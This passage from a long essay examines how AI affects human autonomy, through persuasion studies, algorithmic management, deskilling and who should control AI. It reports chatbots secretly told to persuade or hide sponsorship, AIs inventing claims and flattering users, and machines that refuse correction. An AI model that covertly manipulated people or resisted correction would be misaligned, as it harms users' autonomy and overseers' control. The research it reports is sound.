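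Preferences can also change slowly, without any single message causing the change. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the example of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides it never wanted them. In the same way, Rosa might stop wanting Friday evenings at home after a year of being unable to afford them. A recommender system, a program that chooses which songs, videos or posts to show people, may have a similar effect if people come to like what it keeps showing them.

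It is difficult to decide when such a change undermines authenticity. Nobody could look through every song on a streaming service, and editors and librarians narrowed people's choices long before software did. Christman's test relies on critical reflection, but someone who gets her news and entertainment mostly from one recommender will also reflect using the material it has shown her. The test is more reliable if she can see how the system selects material and what it leaves out.

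AI can also strengthen authenticity. Prunkl notes in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI* that it can help people think through complex decisions and overcome their biases, for example in medicine. An assistant that asked Rosa whether she really wanted to work late would use much the same knowledge of her habits as the app that kept her on the road.

### Surveillance, gatekeeping and dependence

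Surveillance reduces people's agency partly by making existing rules much easier to enforce. Suppose Rosa, a courier, wants to make a short detour to check on her father. The visit is worth £5 to her, and her firm deducts £20 from her pay if it catches her off the route. If a dispatcher notices one detour in ten, the expected cost is £2, so she goes. If an app tracks her location and reports every detour, the cost rises to £20, so she doesn't. The rule and the penalty are the same in both cases, but without the app she is free to visit him because watching her all the time would be too expensive.

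Gatekeeping affects which options people have. Prunkl gives the example of automated loan decisions, which can seriously limit what applicants can do with their lives. The danger is greater when many organisations rely on one program. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects 20% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given sound applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same program and it gives an applicant the same result every time, the chance is 1 in 5. The chance for real lenders falls somewhere in between, because they use different programs but often similar data.

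A lender gains outside control over an applicant only if it uses its decisions to steer her. If she starts avoiding certain shops because the lender marks down people who use them, and the lender wants this effect, then it controls part of her life even if it has never lent her money.

Dependence is harder to judge, because everybody depends on something. Prunkl points out that people already rely on fire, electricity and each other, so hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy required independence. She judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. Exit costs make this more concrete. A courier who has always followed the app's directions may never learn the streets, and her customer ratings may be worthless to another firm. Neither fact restricts what she can do today, but both make it harder for her to leave, so she is less able to object when the firm changes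 its terms.

### People, machines and drift

Prunkl also sorts risks by whether AI serves mainly as a tool for someone's purpose or plays a more active part in choosing the means. Combining this distinction with the two conditions of personal autonomy gives four kinds of case.

| | AI mainly as a tool | AI with a more active role |
|---|---|---|
| **Authenticity** | Researchers adjust Facebook users' feeds to see whether their moods change | A video recommender finds that extreme videos keep people watching |
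| **Agency** | A government uses facial recognition to follow its critics | A self-driving car tailgates another to stop its passenger from braking |

In a thought experiment by El Mhamdi and colleagues, Adam and Beatrix are in separate self-driving cars on a narrow lane, with Adam in front. He is nervous and keeps pressing the brake, which also delays Beatrix. When her car is very close, he avoids braking for fear of a collision. Her car is trained to finish its journey quickly, so it may learn to tailgate him. It would then be shaping Adam's choices, although neither Beatrix nor any engineer had intended this.

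Many cases are less clear-cut. YouTube wanted to recommend relevant videos and measured relevance by how long people watched. The recommender learned to lead viewers towards increasingly extreme material. Nobody at YouTube had specified that kind of content, but the company had a commercial interest in keeping people on the site. Once a company knows how its system gets results and leaves it running, it is reasonable to treat those methods as the company's own.

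Whether a machine can control someone depends on whether it can have goals. Chin and colleagues are willing to say that an AI sets goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. On that view, Rosa is under the system's control once it sets its own rate and ignores the firm. Someone who thinks that only people have goals would say instead that the system is malfunctioning. The disagreement makes little difference to Rosa's work, but it affects the remedy, because limits on what the firm may do will not help if the firm has no influence over the system.

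People may also lose control without any person or machine steering them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that small steps in AI development could erode human influence over society, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. Part of the argument is that institutions roughly serve people's interests because they need people to take part. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them fairly content. If machines did most of the work, that reason would be weaker, even if every law stayed the same.

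A small-scale version could happen to a town's restaurants. One joins a delivery app because its rivals have, then lets its own drivers go. Other restaurants do the same, and customers stop ordering by phone. Ten years later, no restaurant in town can sell a takeaway meal without the app. This is not outside control, because no one steered the restaurants towards that result, but it makes outside control much easier to acquire, since anyone who buys the app can now dictate terms to all of them.

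*Why do we need social singularity?* examines two scenarios of gradual disempowerment.

This 2026 critique notes that accounts of this kind assume, openly or not, that progress in AI will continue without interruption. That assumption looks fairly safe at present. The claim that the drift would be practically irreversible is more doubtful. Chin and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna cut its workforce and credited AI chatbots, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. It could rehire because people still knew how to do the work, which may not be true after a generation.

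*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interests. As AI got better at making decisions, people would hand more of them over, until deciding for themselves only made their lives worse. Institutions would then begin to resist human decisions, and people would lose the skills they needed to start making those decisions again. Krook compares the result to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after their own interests.

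Krook assumes that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy, which is too strong if it covers every decision people hand over. He also underestimates the reasons to choose for oneself. A stranger might pick a better career for someone than she would, but it can still make sense for her to pick her own because she cares about having chosen it. The step where institutions resist human decisions is more troubling. If insurers stopped covering doctors who overruled an AI, for example, handing decisions over would no longer be voluntary.

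### Does a machine's autonomy come at people's expense?

Some writers on AI ethics fear that people become less autonomous as machines become more so. Prunkl argues that a machine's operational autonomy and a person's autonomy are so different that there is no inherent trade-off between them.

On authenticity, Prunkl argues that whether a system manipulates people or helps them think depends on its design and use, not on how independently it works. On agency, she asks whether people give up autonomy when they delegate a task. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to choose and buy her groceries. He decides what to buy, but nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he brings back. Prunkl concludes that voluntary, informed delegation does not reduce a person's autonomy, whether they delegate to a person or a machine.

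Prunkl acknowledges that Sarah may have had no time to shop and no choice but to ask John. She argues that dependence is normal, and that we should ask whether it is defensible and whether it threatens freedoms and opportunities that society considers fundamental. This seems right for Sarah, who can start doing her own shopping again when she is less busy.

Rosa's case is different because the firm, not Rosa, delegated the job of assigning work, and she has to live with the result. It is as if Sarah's landlord had hired John to choose her food. Floridi and Cowls propose that humans should decide which decisions to delegate and be able to reverse that choice, but Prunkl notes that it is unclear whether "humans" means users, operators or citizens. If it means the firm's managers, the arrangement satisfies the proposal without benefiting Rosa.

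Her conclusion still holds, because Rosa's loss does not depend on the system's autonomy. Rosa would lose the same eight refusals if the firm employed a hundred human dispatchers who strictly enforced the 90% rate, and she would lose none if the system were just as autonomous but the rate stayed at 80%.

Still, human dispatchers rarely enforce a rule so strictly. A dispatcher might ignore a missed target because Rosa's son was ill, and a hundred dispatchers would cost far more than a program. Replacing them makes strict enforcement affordable and removes people who might have refused to go along with it. A machine's autonomy does not itself take control away from people, but it can make it much cheaper for someone else to do so. Prunkl's view is compatible with this, since she accepts that risks to agency may become more pressing as AI spreads.

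### Freedom and unchecked power

On Prunkl's account, we would naturally judge whether Rosa has lost autonomy by comparing her values and options before and after the change. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say she was already unfree when the rate was 80%. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and contrasts a free person with a slave, who depends on a master's will however kind the master is.

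In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference in a choice as removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. Adding a penalty counts as replacing an option, so raising the acceptance rate was interference. Pettit considers a person dominated in a choice if someone else can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they ever do.

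*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) holds that freedom means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Pettit's example is an employee whose employer could fire her for speaking out about politics. If the employer lets her say what she likes at election time, she still speaks only with the employer's permission. Rosa likewise refused 18 jobs a week only with the firm's permission, because it could have raised the rate on any night it chose. A promise never to raise the rate would therefore not make her free unless something held the firm to it.

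Moen defends a rival view called pure negative freedom, on which a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents them from doing it, so unused power does not reduce anyone's freedom. On this view, Rosa lost freedom on the night of the change, when she could no longer refuse 18 jobs and keep her Friday shift. This fits the common-sense idea that something happened to her that night. But it explains less about the months before, when she may have kept quiet about unsafe bicycles to avoid annoying the firm.

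That silence is a good reason to take unused power seriously. Hamilton makes the same point about a slave who adjusts his behaviour to suit a master who never has to intervene. If Rosa reliably does what the firm wants because of what it might do, and the firm counts on this, she is under its outside control even before it changes any settings. If she doesn't know about the power or doesn't care, Pettit would still call it domination, but the firm isn't steering her.

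Critics often object that Pettit's view counts too many relationships as domination. Strong people could overpower weaker ones, and persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, but it seems wrong to say that they dominate everyone they meet. Pettit replies that domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects a person's basic liberties, such as managing her own affairs, and that trivial penalties may not matter. His test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power. Rosa could probably pass this test if she could get an equally good job tomorrow, but not if the firm is the only one in town.

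AI could also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and are free of biases from mood, hunger or pride. A foreman who gives the best shifts to his friends has the kind of power Pettit objects to, and a program that applied one published rule to everyone would take it away from him. But someone still has to choose the rule, and in Rosa's firm, discretion that was spread among many dispatchers now belongs to one manager, who can change the terms for every courier overnight. Sparks and Jayaram accept that algorithms reduce domination only under the right conditions. For example, if a bank uses one to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions.

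The philosopher Frank Lovett argued that reliably enforced public rules reduce domination even if the people subject to them had no part in writing them. If the firm could change the rate only once a year and with a month's notice, Rosa would be less exposed to its whims, even at 90%, and would have time to look for other work. She would be more secure, but she would not get back her eight refusals, because a public and predictable rule can still be harsh.

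Pettit's theory is harder to apply to the system that sets its own rate. He holds that a dominator must be aware of its power to interfere, and it is doubtful that a scheduling program is aware of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in warehouses and delivery work, where algorithms assign tasks and cut the hours of people who fall behind, and workers usually have no way to contest this. Republican theorists typically reply that people dominate others through such systems. This reply is convincing if the firm could switch the system off and chooses not to. If the firm could not, no one would dominate Rosa in Pettit's sense, but she would still lose her Friday shift if she refused a sixth job.

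## What evidence is there that AI reduces people's autonomy?

If a chatbot talks a man out of supporting a new runway, it has influenced him. This is evidence of control only if somebody wanted him to change his mind and could rely on the chatbot to make him do so. Whether he lost any autonomy is a separate question. If the chatbot showed him accurate noise figures he had never seen, he may be more autonomous than before. If it invented the figures, or if he would drop his new opinion on learning how he came by it, he has lost some authenticity.

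Most studies measure how much people's beliefs or choices changed, and few check whether people endorse the change. Researchers are usually the ones trying to influence people, and their experiments show what a company or government could do with the same tool, but not that any has done it.

### Chatbots that argue

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The average effect was 9.4 points.

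AI persuaded people much more by packing the conversation with factual claims than by tailoring its message to each person, the method many people fear. Giving the models personal information added less than half a point on average. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. In those conditions, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

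Persuading people with accurate claims does not damage their authenticity, but people seem unable to tell when claims are inaccurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied to them.

In those experiments, with 6,923 people, AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a few minutes.

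Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Anyone who wants to change people's beliefs permanently would have to keep talking to them, but a campaign that reaches voters the night before an election needs the effect to last only a day.

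Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a chatbot urged people to sign a real petition. The chatbot raised the share who signed, with their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

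Those supporters do not seem to have lost authenticity or agency, because the chatbot got them to act on a view they already held, as a friend collecting signatures might. But an organisation that uses such a chatbot still gains some control over how many signatures it gets.

In all of these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of these voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used the ordinary assistant, and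 some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers spread, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of *d* can be turned into a probability:

*p* = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here *p* is the chance that a random person who received the persuasion ends up closer to the chatbot's side than a random person who did not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, *p* is 50%. The open conversation raises it to about 60%, and eight weeks of secret persuasion to about 51%.

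The owner of such an assistant would have almost no control over what a particular user believes. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Those who encountered the arguments changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The attempt also had a commercial cost, because users in this group were more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to keep using it.

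A determined company might have more effect if it trained a model to be more persuasive, or had it raise the subject more often and accepted that more users would notice. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Quiet persuasion can therefore work once the topic comes up, but the topic seldom comes up in ordinary use.

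### Sponsored books

Shoppers raise the subject of what to buy themselves, which gives sellers a chance to persuade them that political campaigners usually lack. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

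| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

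Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference, but the share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The warning and labels may not have helped at all, since the drop in that share from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing outside control, because the chatbot serves the seller's goal and its effect is predictable across many shoppers. With 1,000 similar shoppers, the persuasive chatbot would get about 612 to choose a sponsored book, give or take 30, compared with 224 for the search engine. It would still have about a four in ten chance of failing with any one shopper.

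The experiment also included a test close to Christman's test of authenticity, which asks whether people stand by a choice after reflection. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the swap again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book did not stand by that choice.

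The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so some of it may reflect annoyance at being sold to. The stakes were also low, since most people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and they might resist much harder when buying a car.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people. Their topics included the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

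In the later experiments, people's views moved towards the assistant's. The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggested text, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Most participants did not notice the bias. The researchers tried warning people beforehand and telling them afterwards, "and nothing helped", one of the researchers, Naaman, told Scientific American.

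*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests an explanation, based partly on logs of 1,291 writing sessions. When suggestions are on screen, writers spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more judging and developing the ones the assistant offers.

These experiments are the best laboratory evidence of damage to authenticity, because people changed their views under an influence that most of them could not see. But the new views do not clearly fail Christman's test, because people kept them when the researchers told them about the bias. They may really have endorsed those views, or they may have been unable to tell which of their thoughts came from the assistant.

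Whoever sets the assistant's bias gains some control over people's opinions, at least while they are writing about a topic the bias concerns. The researchers chose the topics in this study too, so biased suggestions in everyday emails might have as little effect as the secret campaign for or against basic income.

Writing assistants can also misrepresent people even when nobody has configured them to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote short political opinions and then edited an AI's version. In the main study, writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

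Readers who did not know which texts were the AI versions thought the writers of those versions held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8). Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning them about this distortion did not change what they chose. Training a second model to pick out less distorted versions reduced the distortion, but writers were then less willing to accept the text.

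The writers' opinions had not changed, and about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their view better than their own text did. The writers lost some control over how others saw them, but no one else gained that control.

An AI can also change people's judgement without anyone intending it to. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answers of a biased AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased.

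### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people lose autonomy in their ordinary use of AI. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to check 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from a week in December 2025 for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let Claude make decisions or take actions that ought to reflect their own values.

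Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of this kind daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

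These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. They counted actual harm only when the conversation contained signs of it. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with their values. All three counts are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

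Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". This is almost exactly what Christman means by alienation, and is stronger evidence of lost authenticity than a shift on an opinion scale. Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so Christman's test would miss them unless they later learned the truth.

In most of these cases, the user asked for a verdict or a script and got one, and nobody appears to have been steering them. But a company could come to profit from such conversations. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks, though much less often when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted flattering chatbots more and often called them "objective".

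Companies that trained models to maximise ratings like these might teach them to flatter and to take over decisions. But in a test on invented conversations, a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could reflect a change in Claude or its users, or only a change in who left ratings. The study also covers only one company's product, examines each conversation in isolation and relies on an imperfect classifier. Its percentages are better for comparing topics than for estimating how many people AI has harmed.

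### Management by software

At work, it is much clearer who is trying to control whom. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. The survey covered over 6,000 mid-level managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

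According to the OECD, 40% of managers in France said their firms used algorithmic management software to evaluate workers, compared with 27% in Italy and 11% in Japan. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* describes evaluation tools as highly prevalent only in the United States. Managers often thought the software improved their decisions, but they also worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that they could not easily follow the software's logic, and that workers' health was not well protected.

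The OECD survey shows that many employers have the means to control workers more closely, but not that workers have fewer options than before. FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, describes a Norwegian survey of workers in which algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy at work, heavier workloads and more stress. In a Finnish survey, fewer than half of workers were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithms or felt able to influence their use.

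If the software caused these differences, workers lost agency and their employers gained control over them. The surveys can't establish that it did, because firms that already give workers little freedom may also be the most eager to buy the software. The Norwegian report adds that the harms are not inevitable and seem to depend heavily on workplace conditions, as one would expect if the employer's rules mattered more than the program that applies them.

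### Skills that fade

People can also lose agency by forgetting how to do something. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats competence as a condition of autonomy within a field. A professional who loses a skill may become less able to tell when a machine is wrong and less confident about overruling it.

The most direct evidence comes from a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, which covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months after, the share fell to 22.4%.

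This is a large fall for a skill that saves lives, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Six months is also too short to show whether the doctors' skills would have recovered or declined further.

AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors, using past records, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

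Buijsman and colleagues cite older studies of other professions. Auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were worse at audit tasks than similarly experienced colleagues. Financial professionals said they knew less about their customers as they relied more on AI. In a newer study, students gave classmates better feedback with an AI's help, but their feedback got worse when the researchers took the AI away. The students may have failed to learn the skill rather than lost it.

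Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may lose nothing important if she can no longer code alone but writes better programs with AI. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who use GPS and cannot navigate by the stars. A doctor's skill matters more, because patients depend on it whenever the AI is unavailable or wrong. A doctor who gets worse at finding adenomas also becomes more dependent on the company that sells the software, although this alone doesn't give anyone control over her.

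### Evidence that AI helps

The best evidence that AI can increase autonomy also comes from persuasion experiments. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. People who stop believing something false are better able to act on their own values, so if the AI's claims are accurate, they gain autonomy even though someone set out to change their minds.

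AI has also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, in research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. The benefit of using chatbots to reduce such beliefs therefore depends heavily on whether the chatbot's claims are true, which its deployer can influence and its users cannot easily check. It also depends on people who hold these beliefs choosing to discuss them with a chatbot outside an experiment.

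AI may also give people options or knowledge in other ways that none of the experiments and surveys described here measured. A blind man can have an AI describe a letter to him. A patient can learn what to ask her doctor about a new drug, and a worker who cannot afford a lawyer can find out what his contract entitles him to. Researchers who look mainly for harm will tend to make AI's overall effect on autonomy seem worse than it is.

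People's satisfaction is not a good substitute for these measurements. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, shoppers liked the chatbots better than the search engine but were no more confident that they had chosen the right book.

### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies followed people for years. The longest follow-up took place ten months after the conversation, and the longest experiment with repeated persuasion lasted eight weeks. Its weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, which is mildly reassuring. But we can't draw conclusions from an eight-week experiment about people who have asked an assistant for advice every day since childhood, or whose tastes have slowly adapted to what a recommender offers.

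Comparisons with older media are also limited. In the 2025 persuasion study, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. Velez and colleagues note that their secret campaign had an effect similar to the one political advertisements have on how much voters like a candidate. Salvi and colleagues compared chatbots with a search engine. None of these studies compared years of using an AI assistant with years of reading one newspaper or watching one television channel, which can also shape what people believe without their noticing.

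The gap in evidence is wider for work, because the surveys do not compare software with human managers who enforce the same rules. A delivery company could test the difference by randomly assigning some depots to software and others to human dispatchers, with the same targets and penalties, and comparing how many unwanted jobs couriers had to accept.

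## Who should control AI systems, and what would protect individuals?

If an employer or advertiser can use an obedient AI system to steer people, human control over AI is good for some people and bad for others. Nyholm asks when complete control over AI is clearly good, and calls this question the new control problem. Writers who fear losing control of AI usually assume that more control is better, because they value it as a means to safety. Nyholm points out that people value some kinds of control for their own sake and condemn others, depending on who controls whom or what.

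### Self-control and control over other people

Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself. The Stoics treated it as part of virtue, and Kant thought it could be part of a person's inner worth. Control over another adult is very different: most people think slavery, the extreme case, is wrong even if the master never gives a cruel order.

Nyholm argues that control over AI can be a form of self-control when the system extends its user's agency. Suppose a woman has an AI agent book her travel. It pursues her goals, so she is acting through it, and controlling it is part of controlling what she does. If it buys tickets she never wanted, she has lost some control over her conduct. Nyholm compares this to someone who drinks too much and then loses control of his car.

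He is much more uneasy about robots that look and act like people. He doubts that such robots will have minds, but thinks that wanting complete control over one could still symbolise a wish to control people. But leaving one uncontrolled might be unsafe, so he would rather nobody built humanoid robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for children with autism.

The idea of extended agency has a more serious problem when the user is an organisation. Nyholm suggests that a police force, a hospital or a social media company shows a kind of group self-control when it controls its AI, and he counts this as a virtue. But these organisations use AI on other people. When a delivery firm's scheduling software does exactly what the firm wants, the firm is controlling both itself and its couriers, so the same act is both a good and a bad kind of control. Nyholm mentions Kant's condition that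 self-control is good without qualification only when a good will accompanies it. This helps with the problem because it implies that a firm's discipline is no better than the goals it pursues.

The philosopher Vacek replies that Nyholm is wrong to focus on complete control and too quick to condemn control over others. Nobody wants complete control, even over a person. A jealous man may want to decide what his partner wears, but not how often she blinks. An owner who dictated everything an AI system did would lose most of the benefit of having it. People want considerable control, which is control extensive and robust enough for the situation.

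Considerable control over another person is often acceptable, and some jobs require it. A scientist who leads a research project must make sure her team does the research and meets professional standards. Such roles also limit what a person may control. An employer may check his employees' work but not interfere with their religion or free time, and a teacher may stop a pupil smoking in class but not order him to befriend someone he can't stand.

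Vacek's roles are a better guide than a simple contrast between controlling oneself and controlling others. They explain why a delivery firm may tell a courier which restaurant to go to, and why a rule that makes her late to collect her son from school is harder to defend. In many of Vacek's examples, the person in charge is also responsible for what the people under them do, as when an employer compensates someone an employee has injured. A company that uses software to direct its couriers but treats them as independent businesses wants to control them without taking on that responsibility.

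Vacek admits that it is not trivial to say how far a role's authority extends. If only the person in charge decides where that authority ends, the limit protects nobody.

### Which humans?

"Human control" can mean control by the AI model's developer, the deployer, the user or the public. Each can change different things.

| Who has control | What they can change | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
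| Developer | The model's training and safeguards | Can correct a fault for every customer at once | One bad decision also reaches every customer |
| Deployer | The system's goals and settings in one organisation | Knows the work and can answer for the results | May profit at the expense of workers or customers |
| User | What the system does for them | Knows their own aims best | May harm others or misunderstand the system |
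| Public | The law, through elections, regulators and courts | Includes the people whom the system affects | Acts slowly, and a majority may neglect a minority |

None of these groups should control everything. A developer is in the best position to stop a model from helping anyone make a weapon, but it should not decide when a particular courier works. A patient should decide what an assistant reminds her to do, but not how a hospital ranks everyone who needs a scan. It makes more sense to assign control separately for each goal, to whoever has the knowledge to pursue it and a reason to care about the people it affects.

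A courier may belong only to the last group. She did not train the model, does not set the firm's goals, and may use the app only to receive instructions. Public control is therefore her main protection unless she belongs to a union, but governments can abuse it. In June 2026, a government ordered an American laboratory to disable two models in response to a security problem. A government could use similar powers to make a company's models report people who criticize the government.

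### Obedient systems and systems nobody can correct

A small group could gain enormous power by commanding AI systems that always obey. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, some of whom refuse orders or tell the newspapers. A minister who told a hundred officials to strike his opponents off the electoral register could not count on all of them to do it quietly, but an obedient AI system might do it in an afternoon.

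OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that under an earlier version, whoever had the highest level of access could direct the system toward any objective. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes a future in which control over AI is "concentrated in the hands of a few". That is a welcome aim, but the company still writes the rules for its own models, so outsiders have to rely heavily on its good intentions.

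The opposite danger is a system that nobody can correct, whatever their intentions. Protecting against one danger can make the other worse. A machine that refuses bad orders is some defence against a tyrant, but it may misjudge which orders are bad and refuse to let anyone fix it. If responsible people control a machine, it can be safe for it to accept every correction, but it would also accept corrections from a tyrant.

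Obedient machines could help a ruler keep power and pass it on, so the fact that rulers eventually die or lose office may not make these machines better than uncorrectable ones. For everyone else, a system that only the ruler can correct is not very different from one that nobody can.

One way to reduce both dangers is to make it hard to give a system new goals and easy to stop it. Suppose three officials, acting independently, oversee a system that pays out benefits. All three must agree to change its goals, but any one can stop it. If each would consent to an abusive change one time in ten, the chance that all three consent is one in a thousand (0.1³). If each has a 70% chance of noticing a serious fault, the chance that at least one notices is about 97% (1 − 0.3³).

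The arrangement also causes more needless stops. If each of the three officials has a 5% chance of stopping the system by mistake in a given month, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and people may go without their payments. The protection also depends on the officials being independent. If one minister can dismiss all three, dividing control among them in the software achieves little, because the chance of an abusive change could be as high as the chance that the minister wants one.

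### Choosing what to delegate

The case of Rosa, the courier who loses her Friday shifts if she refuses too many jobs, is a useful test of proposals to protect individuals. One such proposal is Floridi and Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model, under which people choose what to delegate to AI and can take it back. Prunkl quotes their view that machine autonomy should be "restricted and made intrinsically reversible" in case human autonomy needs protection.

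The right to reverse a decision to delegate is valuable because people often learn what they have given up only afterwards. A man who lets an assistant manage his diary may notice after a month that he never sees his friends. If he can take the diary back, he is not bound by his original decision.

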